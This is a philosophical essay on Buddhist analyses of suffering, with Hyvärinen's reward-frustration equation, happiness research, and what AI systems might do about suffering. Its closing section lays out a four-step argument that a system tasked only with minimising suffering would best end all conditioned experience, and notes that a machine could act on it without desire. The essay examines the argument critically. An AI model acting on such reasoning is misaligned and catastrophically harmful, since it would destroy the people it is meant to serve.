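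Research on addiction fits the image of the leper well. Robinson and Berridge (1993) argued that repeated drug use makes the brain systems behind wanting more sensitive, so that addicts want the drug more and more without liking it any better. But most pleasures are not much like addictive drugs. Harris grants that an evening at the theatre or a philosophical conversation does not obviously provoke the lust the texts describe, though a Buddhist could answer that the suffering of change is sometimes subtle. The comparison with the leper suits some pleasures, but extending it to all of them needs a further argument.

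### Whether pleasure is only relieved pain

Some Indian Buddhists argued that pleasure doesn't exist and that what people call pleasure is pain easing. Vasubandhu reports their argument and replies to it in the same treatise that contains his line on pleasant feeling. Hanner (2021), in *Abhidharmakośabhāṣya (Treasury of Metaphysics with Self-Commentary)*, describes the treatise as an exposition of the teachings of the early Sarvāstivāda school and a record of the disputes around them.

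The sceptics argue that people find things agreeable only when they have been suffering from hunger, thirst, cold, heat, fatigue or desire. Food pleases the hungry, and a fire pleases someone who has come in from the cold. A porter who shifts his load from one shoulder to the other feels better for a moment, although he is carrying just as much. The sceptics also argue that the supposed causes of pleasure are unreliable, because too much food or warmth becomes unpleasant, which would be odd if food or warmth really caused pleasure. And they quote the Buddha's remark that whatever is felt is included in dukkha.

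Vasubandhu answers each point. He says that an object and a body in a certain state together cause pleasure, and that the same object will please again whenever the body returns to that state. A second dinner fails to please because the diner's body has changed. The argument from relief also fails where there was no pain to relieve, since someone who catches a delicious smell was not in pain beforehand for want of it. (Plato uses smells for the same purpose in the *Republic*.) To explain the Buddha's remark, Vasubandhu cites another discourse in which the Buddha says he was referring to the impermanence of conditioned things.

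The reply most relevant to the suffering of change concerns attachment. In Korin's account, Vasubandhu asks who would ever become attached to pleasant feeling if it were undesirable in itself. People with insight turn away from pleasure because it takes great effort to get, distracts from what is good, leads towards suffering, and doesn't last, but these defects don't make it unpleasant while it is present.

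The scriptures mostly support Vasubandhu's view. In MN 59, a discourse translated on Access to Insight, a carpenter and a monk argue over whether the Buddha taught two kinds of feeling or three. The monk lists pleasant, painful and neutral feeling, while the carpenter counts neutral feeling as a peaceful kind of pleasure. Both include pleasant feeling. The ancient commentary goes further than the carpenter and calls even the complete cessation of feeling a pleasure, though not a felt one.

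The Madhyamaka school, which denies that anything has a fixed nature of its own, made a different argument against the reality of pleasure. In the Tsadra Foundation's translation, Śāntideva, an eighth-century Indian monk, asks why good food gives no pleasure to a person in grief if pleasure is real. He also asks why pain doesn't trouble people in the middle of their joy if it is real in itself. He thinks that neither has a nature apart from the circumstances and how the mind takes them, which is different from claiming that pleasure is really a form of pain.

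An opponent then suggests that pain might survive inside pleasure, too subtle to notice. Tsadra Foundation's *Bodhicaryāvatāra · Verse 9.90* collects several commentaries on this exchange. The Tibetan scholar Mipham (1846–1912) compares such pain to a drop of brine in a large quantity of treacle, but rejects the suggestion. He argues that a pleasure strong enough to drive out the gross part of a pain should drive out the subtle part too, much as fierce heat leaves nothing cold on the surface it warms. If the opponent replies that the subtle pain is there but feels like a mild pleasure, Mipham answers that it is then a mild pleasure, and asks why it should be called pain.

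Mipham's question also applies to Harris's suggestion that the dissatisfaction underlying an enjoyable evening might count as a subtle pain. If the person can't feel it even when paying careful attention, "pain" is the wrong word. If meditators learn to feel it, it may always have been there or their training may have produced it, and it is hard to see how they could tell which. The better reading of the leper is probably that craving leaves a person unsatisfied in the sense that getting the object doesn't end the wanting. This concerns how the person will go on to think and act, and it can be true of someone who is having a very good time.

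If pleasure were only relief, a machine that kept people permanently fed, rested and warm would also end their pleasures, and giving anyone a treat would achieve nothing. If Vasubandhu is right, as the example of smells suggests, pleasure is a real benefit despite its defects, and a helper can reasonably try to provide it.

### What an external system can secure

An external system can do a lot about loss. It can prevent some losses, as when a smoke alarm saves a house or a program saves a deposit by detecting a fraudulent transfer. It can delay others, as a heart failure drug does, or replace what was lost, as a backup does when a hard drive is wiped. But replacement works only for things that have substitutes. A chatbot trained on a dead woman's messages can produce similar ones, which may comfort her son or make him feel worse, but they don't replace her.

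AI could plausibly help with all of this, and with the labour and the insect bites. It would have less effect on the quarrels, because only some of them are over things a richer society can supply, such as food or land. Others are over who comes first. In the chapter *Reprogramming the brain to reduce suffering* of his book on suffering and AI, the computer scientist Aapo Hyvärinen observes that not everybody can have the best cars or the best wines. More productive machines would not change this, since only one house on a street can be the largest.

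Medicine has made more progress with disease than with the prince's other two conditions. Nobody has yet stopped human ageing, and everyone still dies. Researchers may learn to slow ageing, perhaps with much help from AI, and a longer healthy life would be worth having. But it would only postpone the losses the prince had in mind, and someone who lives to 150 will have more people and places to part from.

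A more secure supply of pleasant things also leaves craving unchanged. With golems guarding him, Bhaddiya would have been calm but would still have wanted to keep his kingdom. According to the Buddha's comparison with the leper, he might have been worse off, since craving grows as people feed it. Craving seems to grow this way with addictive drugs and some gambling, but it may not with ordinary comforts such as central heating.

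An external system might be able to act on craving directly, as the physician did. The usual Buddhist method is training, but some drugs already lower particular cravings. Hendershot and colleagues (2025) gave 48 adults with alcohol use disorder weekly injections of either a placebo or semaglutide, a medicine for diabetes and obesity. Over nine weeks, those on semaglutide reported less craving for alcohol and had fewer drinks on the days they drank. For an alcoholic, this is closer to the leper's cure than a better supply of alcohol would be. But a patient who has lost the urge to drink may be as desperate as ever to keep a job or a lover, and may still think such things can last.

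If a machine could make pleasure last forever, and also end old age, disease and death, the prince would have nothing left to object to. Harris draws the opposite conclusion from the verse about firewood, arguing that for a person with craving, a room full of women whose beauty never faded would be the ultimate torment, because it would provoke endless wanting and satisfy none of it. This inference assumes that the pleasure makes people want more. It would not apply to a device that produced steady contentment, with no wish for anything further, and neither would the argument from loss while the device kept running. Buddhists imagine something similar in their heavens, where the gods enjoy themselves for immense stretches of time before they die and are reborn somewhere less pleasant.

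### Frustration as a calculation

Hyvärinen tries to explain in computational terms why getting more so often fails to satisfy. *Summary of "Painful Intelligence"* (Hyvärinen, 2024) starts from the idea that brains and computers both take in data, process it and act on the result, so the methods of AI can serve as a model of the mind. In the book itself, suffering is mainly an error signal, which registers that an agent (a person, an animal or a robot) got less reward than it predicted. The agent learns from the signal, but the signal also hurts, at least in people.

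The chapter *Overview of the causes and mechanisms* condenses the theory into one equation:

frustration = perceived shortfall of reward × certainty × attention × (replays + 1)

The shortfall is the expected reward minus the reward obtained. "Expected" has its mathematical meaning here, so someone with a 50% chance of ten pieces of chocolate expects five. If the reward is larger than expected, the shortfall is zero and there is no frustration. The shortfall is "perceived" because an agent can react only to what it notices. A diner who wrongly believes the next table got bigger portions may be as annoyed as one who is right.

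Certainty runs from zero to one and measures how sure the agent is of the shortfall. People who receive something in the dark and can't see how much there is have less reason to be upset than people who have counted it. Attention covers both how much the agent notices the shortfall and how seriously the agent takes it. A chess beginner who expects to learn from losing doesn't mind losing so much. Replays are the times the agent goes over the event in memory or imagination. The equation adds one for the event itself, so reliving a humiliation once roughly doubles the suffering.

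The terms multiply, so the total is zero if the shortfall, the certainty or the attention is zero. Stopping the replays can't bring the total to zero, because the event itself still counts once. The numbers below are invented, and only the comparisons between them matter.

| Case | Expected | Obtained | Certainty | Attention | Replays | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 8 |
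| Larger reward | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 |
| Larger reward, then higher expectation | 13 | 9 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 8 |
| Original reward, no replays | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |

In the starting case, suppose a worker hoped for a bonus of 10 (in thousands), got 6, and has since gone over the meeting with the boss three times. The shortfall is 4, attention halves it to 2, and the original event plus three replays multiply that by four, so the frustration is 8. If the employer pays 9 instead, the frustration falls to 2, but all of that benefit is lost if the worker then comes to expect 13. A friend who stopped the worker from brooding over the original bonus would also have cut the frustration to 2, and that benefit would not depend on what the worker expects next year.

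Hyvärinen thinks this kind of catching up is built into any agent that learns from reward. The chapter *Frustration due to reward prediction error* gives the example of a cleaning robot that gets a reward for each speck of dust it picks up. When the robot spends a while in a very dusty building, its predictions rise to match, and the dust soon brings no pleasant surprise. When it goes back to an ordinary room, it suffers badly by comparison. A merciful programmer could tell the robot to stop once it had enough, but Hyvärinen says evolution seems to have given people no such stopping point.

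The robot example doesn't fully explain the jump to 13, though. An agent that only learns to predict its rewards will come to expect 9 if it keeps getting 9, and its shortfall will then be zero. It will no longer be delighted, but it won't be frustrated until the reward drops. To get back to 8, the worker must expect more than experience supports, perhaps because the rise from 6 to 9 suggested that another was due, or because a colleague got 13. Accurate prediction explains why pleasure fades and why loss hurts, which Harris would call object-related drawbacks. Explaining the leper's insatiable wanting requires something more, such as a drive to always have more than one has. Hyvärinen assumes such a drive, since the agent's whole purpose is to maximise reward, but the equation doesn't include it.

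The equation also has no term for physical pain, threat or the self, although Hyvärinen holds that the worst suffering tends to come from threats to one's survival or self-esteem. He treats threat as frustration that the agent anticipates, reasoning that an agent which could never be frustrated would have nothing to fear. Bhaddiya's shortfall in his palace was zero on any given evening, so his fear enters the equation only through the robberies and coups he imagined. The equation also leaves out long-term side effects. Someone who eats chocolate every day may get exactly the reward they expect while they tire of it and ruin their health.

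A deeper problem is that expectation and craving differ. A woman whose husband has been dying for a year may expect his death almost to the day. When he dies, the outcome hardly falls short of her prediction, yet she still grieves. Hyvärinen can say that she suffered earlier, when the diagnosis lowered her predictions. This is surely part of the truth, but it makes her grief on the day he dies hard to explain. Buddhists would say that she knew he would die and still demanded that he not. That demand is craving, and even a perfectly accurate prediction need not weaken it.

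The equation shows that an external system could change the expected reward, the attention paid to a shortfall and the number of replays, as well as the reward itself. A weather app that predicts rain for the picnic lowers the expected reward, so the rain disappoints less. An absorbing game takes attention away from the shortfall and interrupts the replays, though only while it lasts. External systems can also increase suffering, as when advertising raises expectations or a phone adds a replay by showing last summer's photographs of an ex-partner. Hyvärinen has little faith in raising the reward and recommends lowering expectations, much as the Stoic Epictetus advised people going to the baths to picture the splashing, shoving and stealing they would meet there. Lowering expectations in this way takes training and works through what the person learns.

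### Whether gains last

Hyvärinen's case against giving people more depends on how far people get used to having more. The best-known evidence that they do is Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman (1978), which compared 22 lottery winners in Illinois with 22 people from the same areas who had won nothing. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.0 on average and the others at 3.8, a difference that could easily be chance. The winners also took less pleasure in ordinary things such as talking with a friend or eating breakfast. Writers on happiness have repeated this result for decades, and it fits the Buddhist view that pleasure and security do not satisfy. But 22 winners are too few to detect a moderate benefit, and nobody had measured how happy they were before they won.

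A much larger study points the other way. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw and compared large winners with similar players who had won less or nothing. The large winners were more satisfied with their lives, and the difference showed no sign of fading after more than a decade. Because chance decided who won, existing differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the result. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller. Much of the benefit seems to have come from the winners' satisfaction with their finances, so they may have valued the security more than anything they bought.

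Studies of regular income are less encouraging. Di Tella and colleagues (2010) followed several thousand Germans over many years and found that a rise in income went with greater happiness at first, but that people adapted to most of the increase within four years. They found no such adaptation to a rise in occupational status. In an American experiment that began in 2020, Miller and colleagues (2024) compared 1,000 people on low incomes who received $1,000 a month for three years with 2,000 others who received $50 a month. The larger payments reduced stress and improved mental health in the first year, but those improvements had gone by the second year, although the payments continued.

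This last result is close to what Hyvärinen would predict, and it does not fit the expectation that regular payments will steadily reduce distress. But it may have other explanations. The payments began during the pandemic, when conditions were changing for everyone, and $1,000 a month may ease a crisis without ending the insecurity behind it. Dwyer and Dunn (2022) found that a single payment could do good for at least some months. They compared 200 people in seven countries who had each received $10,000 with 100 who had not. The recipients had three months to spend the money and were still happier than the others three months after that. Those in poorer countries gained about three times as much as those in richer ones. Six months is too short to show that a gain is permanent, but the difference between countries makes sense if money does most good where it removes a hardship that would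 otherwise keep recurring.

Experiments on expectation support Hyvärinen's starting point more directly. Rutledge and colleagues (2014) had 26 people make a series of small gambles and report after every two or three of them how happy they were. Their happiness depended less on their total winnings than on whether recent outcomes had been better or worse than expected, and the same pattern appeared in more than 18,000 people who played a version on their phones. Participants were also happier while they looked forward to a good gamble, before they knew the result. Someone who always expects the worst misses that pleasure, a drawback of low expectations that the frustration equation leaves out. The pattern might not hold for events that matter much more than winning a few pounds in a game, such as being promoted or widowed.

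People seem to adapt partly, and at different rates for different things. They get used to a higher salary faster than to a higher rank or a large sum in the bank. Satisfaction with life as a whole also seems to last longer than good mood, at least among the Swedish winners. But we can't tell from a survey of life satisfaction whether anyone's craving has weakened. A rich man may sincerely report that his life is going well and still dread losing his money, as Bhaddiya did.

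The effects of a loss can last as well. Lucas and colleagues (2004) used 15 years of German survey data to follow people who lost their jobs. On average, their satisfaction with life fell sharply and did not fully recover, even after they found work again. Because people do not fully adapt to unemployment, an AI that helped someone keep a job, or that replaced fewer workers, would spare them years of lower satisfaction. They would still be no better prepared for the losses it could not prevent.

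## Pervasive conditioned suffering: what it is and where it could be acted on

Suppose a woman is sitting in an armchair after lunch, feeling no pain and no particular pleasure. Buddhists count this moment as dukkha too. Painful suffering requires an unpleasant feeling and the suffering of change requires a pleasant one, so this must be conditioned suffering.

In SN 36.11, in Dhamma.gift's *Saṁyutta Nikāya*, an early monk is puzzled by two things the Buddha taught. One is that there are three feelings: pleasant, painful and neutral. The other, which the sceptics about pleasure later quoted, is that whatever anyone feels is included in suffering. He asks what the second means, and the Buddha replies that he was referring to the impermanence of formations. Tan counts six explanations in the discourse and takes all of them to be aspects of impermanence.

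The Buddha therefore calls neutral feelings dukkha because they are impermanent, not because they secretly hurt. But impermanence isn't obviously bad. Toothaches are impermanent too, and Dhammadinnā observed that painful feeling is pleasant when it changes. The argument needs a further reason to think that something is wrong with having a feeling because it will pass. Tan thinks the reason is obvious, since an impermanent thing can never truly satisfy. That is plausible for a love affair, but less so for the pressure of an armchair, because nobody expects that feeling to satisfy them.

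The first sermon has a different emphasis. Its list of sufferings ends with the five aggregates "subject to clinging", and Harris reports that the fourth-century philosopher Asaṅga identified this item with conditioned suffering. The phrase "subject to clinging" seems to matter, since the Buddha could have omitted it if the aggregates were suffering simply because they pass. Later Buddhists had scriptural support for locating the problem either in impermanence or in clinging to impermanent things.

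### Rise and fall

Buddhaghosa's definition, "oppressed by rise and fall", is consistent with SN 36.11. He explains his reasoning in a later chapter of his manual, edhamma's *Purification by Knowledge and Vision of the Way*. He argues that the aggregates are impermanent because they arise, pass away and change. Because they are impermanent, they are painful, by which he means continuously oppressed. Because they are painful, they are not a self, since nobody has power over them. He takes the last two inferences from scripture.

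Buddhist Teachings' *Scriptural Definitions*, a modern exposition, describes oppression as pressure and friction among a thing's parts, which prevent it from staying as it was. Oppression in this sense doesn't require a victim. The woman's quiet mood depends on her blood sugar, the silence of the street and much else, all of it changing. The armchair is oppressed too, because its springs are slowly giving way. On this reading, her moment would be dukkha however calm she was.

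Buddhist Teachings lists "hard to endure" as one of the traditional reasons for calling something dukkha, and explains the phrase as meaning not durable. In English, "endure" can mean to last, which a paper cup does not do for long, or to bear, which is hard to do with a migraine. An argument that moves from one meaning to the other needs a further premise.

Critics can reasonably object that this makes the word "suffering" too broad to be useful. If armchairs suffer, or count as suffering, the word no longer identifies something people have reason to prevent. A doctor who heard that a patient was suffering in this sense would learn nothing about the patient beyond the fact that they exist. The Buddha's enjoyment of an apple would also be suffering, and it is hard to see what anyone should do about that.

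A word can apply very widely and still be informative, as "mortal" is when applied to all people. Buddhaghosa's term also does not cover nirvana, which does not depend on causes and so does not rise and fall.

Buddhists use "dukkha" with three different scopes, which Buddhist Teachings distinguishes. The narrowest covers only painful feeling. The widest covers the instability of everything conditioned, including objects such as armchairs, and "pressure" would be a less misleading translation of it than "suffering". The dukkha of the first noble truth lies between them. It comes from craving and covers what causes trouble for beings with senses, so it excludes the instability of an armchair with nobody in it.

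Buddhaghosa makes a similar distinction in the *Visuddhimagga* (trans. Ñāṇamoli, 1956). He says the states of mind that belong to the path and its results are "suffering due to formations" because they are impermanent. But he does not count them as the noble truth of suffering, which is suffering in the sense that people take up the religious life to understand.

This reading keeps Buddhaghosa's claim from being absurd, but if the widest sense of dukkha means only instability, the fact that a moment is unstable gives nobody a reason to want it to be different. The reason has to come from how the instability affects someone.

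Buddhist Teachings tries to link the two more closely by treating pain as what people feel when the pressure reaches a certain level, and happiness as a reduction in that pressure. It likewise describes cold as only a lower degree of heat. The woman's neutral feeling would then be a mild form of the pressure that hurts when it is stronger. But this again implies that pleasure is only relief. Vasubandhu's example counts against that here too, because a delicious smell can please someone who was in no discomfort beforehand.

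### Tendencies waiting for an occasion

Asaṅga, a leading Mahāyāna thinker, better explains what is wrong with the woman's moment. By tradition he was Vasubandhu's elder half-brother, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vasubandhu* warns that the old biographies are largely legend. According to Harris, Asaṅga describes conditioned suffering as "accompanied by a state of indisposition", meaning that ordinary experience carries latent tendencies and "seeds" that ripen into anger, craving and jealousy when something triggers them.

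The woman in the armchair is not angry. But suppose someone phones to tell her that her mother has left the house to her sister. She may be furious within a minute and writing a letter she will regret within an hour. The call triggered her anger, but she was already disposed to react this way while she felt fine. Tsongkhapa (1357–1419), the Tibetan scholar whose followers founded the Dalai Lamas' school, makes this point when he writes that in times without pain, "myriad sufferings are just on the verge of arising". He calls conditioned suffering the root of the other two forms.

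In the extracts that Korin compiled, Vasubandhu explains how such tendencies work with a comparison from scripture. A crew can steer a boat against the current with great effort, but when they slacken, the boat goes with the stream. In the same way, the mind flows towards its objects unless a person works to free it. The woman's composure may therefore be a poor measure of how strong these tendencies are in her, since nothing has tested them this afternoon.

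These writers also discuss insecurity. The philosopher Āryadeva, writing around 300 CE, observes that nobody can see the first cause of even a single effect, and asks who would not be frightened on seeing how vast its causes are. Harris finds two reasons for fear in this verse. First, a person's present experience depends on a network of causes that they neither control nor understand, so suffering can replace it at any moment. Harris compares this to working for a company that keeps threatening to fire you, which makes the job unsatisfactory even on days when nobody mentions the threat. Second, whatever happens now helps to cause innumerable later events, many of which may be painful.

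Asaṅga also says that "one's welfare is not secure", and he connects this with the doctrine that things disintegrate as soon as they arise. Only advanced meditators can observe this momentary disintegration directly, and everyone else must infer it from the fact that things change. His point doesn't seem to need the doctrine, because the woman's welfare would be just as insecure if her mood, her health and her armchair each lasted a month before failing.

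Insecurity differs from latent tendencies in that liberated people still have it. The Buddha's back could start to hurt at any time. If liberated people are nevertheless free of conditioned suffering, as Harris holds, then the tendencies must be its essential part. Like high blood pressure, they can be present for years without symptoms and still be worth treating.

How much these tendencies matter depends on what lies ahead, so belief in rebirth makes a great difference. Vasubandhu, again in Korin, says that action determines what kind of life comes next, as a seed determines whether rice or wheat grows. Desire, he says, causes there to be a next life at all, as water makes any seed sprout. If he is right, a comfortable woman's craving leads to an indefinite number of further lives, some of them dreadful. If she rejects rebirth, she has only her remaining decades to consider. Her tendencies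 still put her at risk, but much less so, and if she is lucky they may cause her less hardship than years of training would.

### The system a moment belongs to

Harris builds on Asaṅga and Tsongkhapa but has a different emphasis. On this reading, the suffering of change is "atomic", meaning it is a drawback of a particular pleasure, while conditioned suffering is "holistic". Even if the woman's moment has no defect when taken by itself, it is unsatisfactory because it comes from a mind influenced by craving and ignorance and helps keep that mind going.

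Harris gives the example of a stressful, unpleasant job whose high salary pays for caring for one's children and giving to charity. He calls the salary "all the worse for me" because it makes leaving less likely, though most people would call it the good part. A Buddhist can say the same of poetry or of raising children. The Buddhist need only show that children bind a parent to a system that is suffering, not that the children are suffering themselves.

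The argument requires that the cycle of rebirth be bad enough to leave and that there be somewhere better to go. A good meal in prison is still a good meal, unless it keeps the prisoner from leaving when he could. Buddhists believe that people can leave the cycle by reaching nirvana, and that staying in it means many more lives. A reader who doubts both will find it harder to see why a pleasant evening should share the faults of the whole cycle.

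The comparison with the salary is awkward for a machine that supplies comfort. If Harris is right, such a machine could harm people by making them content to stay as they are. It is unclear how often this would happen. The Buddha left a palace, and people who have plenty are sometimes the first to ask what else there is. Poverty and illness can also leave a person without the time or strength to practise.

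Harris also proposes that a mood accompanies this form of suffering: a free-floating unease about the conditions of one's existence, close to what the German philosopher Martin Heidegger called anxiety. Fear has an object, such as an operation or a divorce hearing. Conditioned suffering also covers things people are indifferent to, so this mood can't be a fear of losing or facing anything in particular.

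Some Buddhist writing supports this. The translator Artemus Engle, whom Harris cites, thinks that reflecting on how quickly everything disintegrates produces a profound sense of helplessness. But Buddhaghosa's account suggests otherwise. In the chapter that edhamma reproduces, a meditator reaches a stage at which all formations appear as a terror, much as lions, tigers and flaming coal pits appear to a timid man. Buddhaghosa says that the knowledge itself involves no fear. He compares it to a man who looks at three pits of burning charcoal by a city gate and judges that anyone who falls in will suffer badly, but is not frightened himself. Buddhaghosa also lists freedom from anxiety and fear among the benefits of the stage just before this one.

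Recognising pervasive conditioned suffering may make a beginner anxious, and the anxiety may fade as the recognition becomes clearer. Because anxiety is unpleasant, it is a form of painful suffering. A tranquilliser or a sympathetic chatbot could relieve a person's dread of existence, which would be kind, but it would not change the facts behind the dread.

### Whether anyone has to feel it

Vasubandhu's best-known comment on conditioned suffering is a simile that he quotes as an existing saying. A hair on the palm goes unnoticed, but in the eye it hurts and can do damage. Ignorant people, like the palm, don't notice conditioned suffering, while the noble ones, who have seen the four truths for themselves, feel it as the eye feels the hair. In Korin's extract, he adds that the noble ones find the idea of life in the highest heaven more painful than fools find the idea of life in the worst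 hell.

The simile of the hair makes it easy to imagine a suffering that most people miss. Taken literally, though, it supports the wrong conclusion. A hair on the palm does no harm, so if ordinary people are like the palm, they would do better to leave the hair there and avoid becoming as sensitive as an eye.

Buddhaghosa tells of a man who eats his evening meal, goes to bed and falls asleep. His house catches fire, but he is comfortable until he wakes and sees the flames. Fear then makes him look for a way out, and he finds one. The fire threatened him even while he slept, so he was better off waking, although it frightened him.

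The sleeper is in danger, which is different from being in pain without feeling it. Mipham asked why anyone should call a sensation pain if it feels like a mild pleasure. That question has no good answer if conditioned suffering is a very faint ache, but the objection doesn't apply to danger, since people are often in danger without feeling anything. So on Asaṅga's reading and on Harris's, conditioned suffering can go unnoticed. A philosopher who insists that all suffering must be felt could accept everything they say about the woman in the armchair and object only to their use of the word "suffering".

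Buddhaghosa also explains why people fail to notice. In the chapter from edhamma, he says that continuity hides impermanence, that compactness hides the absence of a self, and that the postures hide pain from a person who pays no attention to continuous oppression. The remark about postures is easy to test. The woman shifts in her chair every few minutes, usually without thinking about it, so the discomfort never builds up. If she sat still for an hour, she would find out how much of her comfort had come from moving.

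People who have lost feeling in the lower body don't feel the discomfort that prompts others to move, so they can develop serious sores from sitting or lying too long in one position. Hospitals give some of them mattresses with air cells that inflate and deflate in turn, which shifts the pressure between different parts of the body.

The woman and the mattress mostly prevent pain, and the sores they prevent are real injuries. But they also hide how much upkeep a comfortable body needs. An AI that adjusted the chair, the heating, the lighting and the music before anyone felt the need would do the same for most of waking life. It would spare people a good deal of painful suffering, but they would have fewer occasions to discover how much their ease depended on it. They might also become harder to please. Buddhist Teachings describes someone who steps out of a comfortably warm room and finds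 the cold extreme, though the people already outside aren't bothered.

Self-reports would miss all of this. If an AI asked the woman every hour to rate her distress from 0 to 10, she would answer 0, which would be an accurate measure of her painful suffering. A liberated person with the same neutral feeling would also answer 0. To tell them apart, the AI would have to know how each reacts when the phone rings. Records of how upset someone gets after a setback, how long they stay resentful, and what they can give up without a struggle would be more informative than any number of ratings taken when nothing is upsetting them.

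The ratings could even move in the wrong direction. A person who starts to meditate may notice for the first time how restless she is and report more unease than before, although her tendencies to anger and craving are weakening. A system that had learned to keep reported distress low might advise her to stop. (It would sometimes be right, because a rise in distress can also mean that the practice is doing her harm.)

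Claiming that people suffer without knowing it is risky, because a teacher could say so of anyone and never be proved wrong. Asaṅga's version is the easiest to check, because it implies that people with strong latent tendencies will react badly when their circumstances change, and that people who have weakened those tendencies will react less. Buddhaghosa's version can't be checked, because it treats every conditioned thing as equally conditioned, so the angriest person alive and the calmest would get the same score.

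### What a liberated person still carries

The liberated person is a test case for all of these readings, because such a person has no craving or ignorance but still has a body, feelings and thoughts that depend on causes. They still have conditioned suffering if the problem is conditionality itself, but not if it is craving and ignorance.

Theravāda writers come close to saying that arahants still have conditioned suffering. A note in Ñāṇamoli's translation quotes an old commentary on Buddhaghosa's manual, which distinguishes nirvana with a remainder from nirvana without one. The remainder is the five aggregates "as objects of clinging", which result from past clinging and last until the arahant's final moment of consciousness. So an arahant sitting comfortably would have a neutral feeling that is impermanent and, in Buddhaghosa's widest sense, suffering. Buddhaghosa excludes the states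 that belong to the path and its results from the noble truth of suffering, but he still counts them as unstable.

In the opening verses of his *Treasury*, as Korin gives them, Vasubandhu divides conditioned things into "impure" ones, to which defilements such as craving can adhere, and "pure" ones, to which they can't. He applies the word "suffering" only to the impure ones. The pure ones include the eightfold path, which depends on causes, and five pure aggregates: morality, concentration, understanding, liberation, and the knowledge that one is liberated. In this scheme, something can arise from causes and pass away without being suffering, so not all Buddhists thought that being conditioned was enough to make a thing suffering.

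However, the five pure aggregates do not include bodily pain, and a body that can hurt is insecure no matter whose it is. Harris says that liberated beings do not experience conditioned suffering, because it requires ignorance and craving. But Harris also defines it as the unsatisfactoriness that any moment has because it depends on causes, and a Buddha's moments depend on causes too. The two statements are consistent only if the definition tacitly refers to ordinary minds, as the phrase "subject to clinging" would suggest.

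The most sensible conclusion is that the arahant is still subject to the instability, but without the effects that made it so troublesome. Pain can still come without warning, as it did for Channa, but it no longer leads to the anger, craving and further lives that Asaṅga and Tsongkhapa had in mind.

The *Treasury* describes what happens to an arahant who "falls away", meaning that a defilement arises again and the person drops back to an earlier stage. On that view the cure can fail, at least for some people, so a helper who weakened someone's craving would have a reason to check on them afterwards.

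### Which causes could weaken

The choice of reading determines what a remedy would have to do.

| Reading | What is wrong with the neutral moment | What would have to change | Can a living person be free of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buddhaghosa | It depends on causes and passes away | The fact that it is conditioned | No |
| Asaṅga and Tsongkhapa | It carries tendencies from which new suffering arises | Craving, ignorance and the tendencies they feed | Yes |
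| Harris | It belongs to a mind that keeps producing suffering | The craving and ignorance that run through that mind | Yes |

If the problem is conditionality itself, no improvement to a life can remove it. A better chair, a longer life and an AI assistant are all conditioned too, and each new service that a person's comfort depends on is one more thing that can fail. Some people have inferred that only an end to existence would help, which is a good reason not to act on this reading without much more argument.

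The Buddha's discourse to the monk Koṭṭhika, which Dhamma.gift prints in Pali and English, is a better guide. In it he applies "suffering" about as widely as Buddhaghosa does, to the eye, eye consciousness, eye contact and any feeling that comes from that contact, whether pleasant, painful or neutral. But for each of these he tells Koṭṭhika to give up only his desire for it, so Koṭṭhika can go on seeing.

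SN 45.165, on Access to Insight, supports the same view. It prescribes the eightfold path for ending all three forms of dukkha, which suggests that practice can affect conditioned suffering. A Theravādin could answer that the path ends this suffering only when an arahant dies and there is no further birth. That reading is consistent with the text, but it makes this form of suffering irrelevant to how anyone's life goes before then.

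If the target is craving and ignorance, an external system can help in some limited ways. It can remove occasions for them to cause suffering. An AI that warned of a stroke, or persuaded the mother to discuss her will with both daughters, would spare the woman some suffering. It could also trace more of Āryadeva's vast network of causes than she can, which would make her future somewhat less uncertain. These gains in security are real and come in degrees. But she would remain just as ready to be furious about something else, and a long run of good luck might deepen her ignorance by leading her to believe that what she has will last.

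Weakening the tendencies is harder. A drug such as semaglutide acts on particular cravings, whereas Asaṅga's "indisposition" is a readiness to crave or resent almost anything. Traditionally, the woman would train her own attention and conduct, and it is disputed whether anyone else could remove her craving for her. On Asaṅga's reading, partial success would still count. If the phone rang and she recognised her anger as it began and didn't write the letter, less new suffering would follow from that afternoon, even if she was angry again by the evening.

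## Whether ending life or consciousness would end suffering

If every conditioned experience is suffering, ending experience may seem to be the surest way to end suffering. The same argument can be applied to a machine.

1. All conditioned experience is suffering.
2. A system's only task is to minimise suffering.
3. Where there is no experience, there is no suffering.
4. So the system does its task best by ending all conditioned experience.

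Step 1 fits Buddhaghosa's reading of conditioned suffering best, but the argument would work with a much weaker premise. A system whose only task was to minimise toothache would also do best in a world with nobody in it. Step 1 adds an answer to the objection that ending experience would also destroy everything good in life, because if pleasures are suffering too, there seems to be nothing good to lose.

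The argument also assumes that ending someone's life ends their experience, which traditional Buddhists deny.

### What the tradition replies

*The Questions of King Milinda*, included in *The Ethics of Suicide*, discussed this puzzle about two thousand years ago. The king points out that the Buddha forbade monks to kill themselves, yet taught people to bring about the end of birth, old age, disease and death. The monk Nāgasena answers that the Buddha made the rule out of mercy towards all the beings who would lose a good person's help. He adds that the Buddha wanted to end the whole succession of rebirths.

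The answer about good people is weak. It bases people's value on their usefulness, which is little comfort to anyone who feels useless, and it no longer applies if a machine removes everyone who might have benefited. The answer about rebirth is much stronger. While craving remains, death leads to another birth, possibly a worse one, and the person loses the chance to make progress in this life. A system that accepted this would have to end craving to end suffering, which is what Buddhists recommend. But only a belief about what happens after death would then stop the system from ending lives, and that safeguard would disappear if the system stopped believing in rebirth.

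Buddhists also count the wish not to exist as a form of craving. In *Itivuttaka 49*, the Buddha describes people who enjoy existence so much that they don't take to his teaching, and others so disgusted by existence that they "relish non-becoming" and think it would be peaceful for the self to perish at death. He considers both groups mistaken. The second group still believes in a self and wants it destroyed. *A Response to Damien Keown's Suicide, Assisted Suicide and Euthanasia* (2015) quotes verses in which an elderly Sāriputta longs for neither death nor life.

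This describes people in despair well. Their wish to stop existing is part of their suffering, and a helper should try to relieve it rather than take it as an instruction. But the reply is a criticism of a motive, so it doesn't refute step 4. A machine could act on the argument without longing for anything, much as a thermostat turns off the heating.

Under Buddhist monastic law, a monk faces expulsion if he intentionally kills a human being, praises death or urges someone to die (*Vinaya Pitaka (1)*, trans. Horner, 2014). The first case in *Parajika 3*, a summary of how the Buddha applied this rule, concerns monks who praised death to a sick monk out of compassion. The summary lists accident, lack of a wish to kill and ignorance of the danger as acceptable excuses, but does not list compassion.

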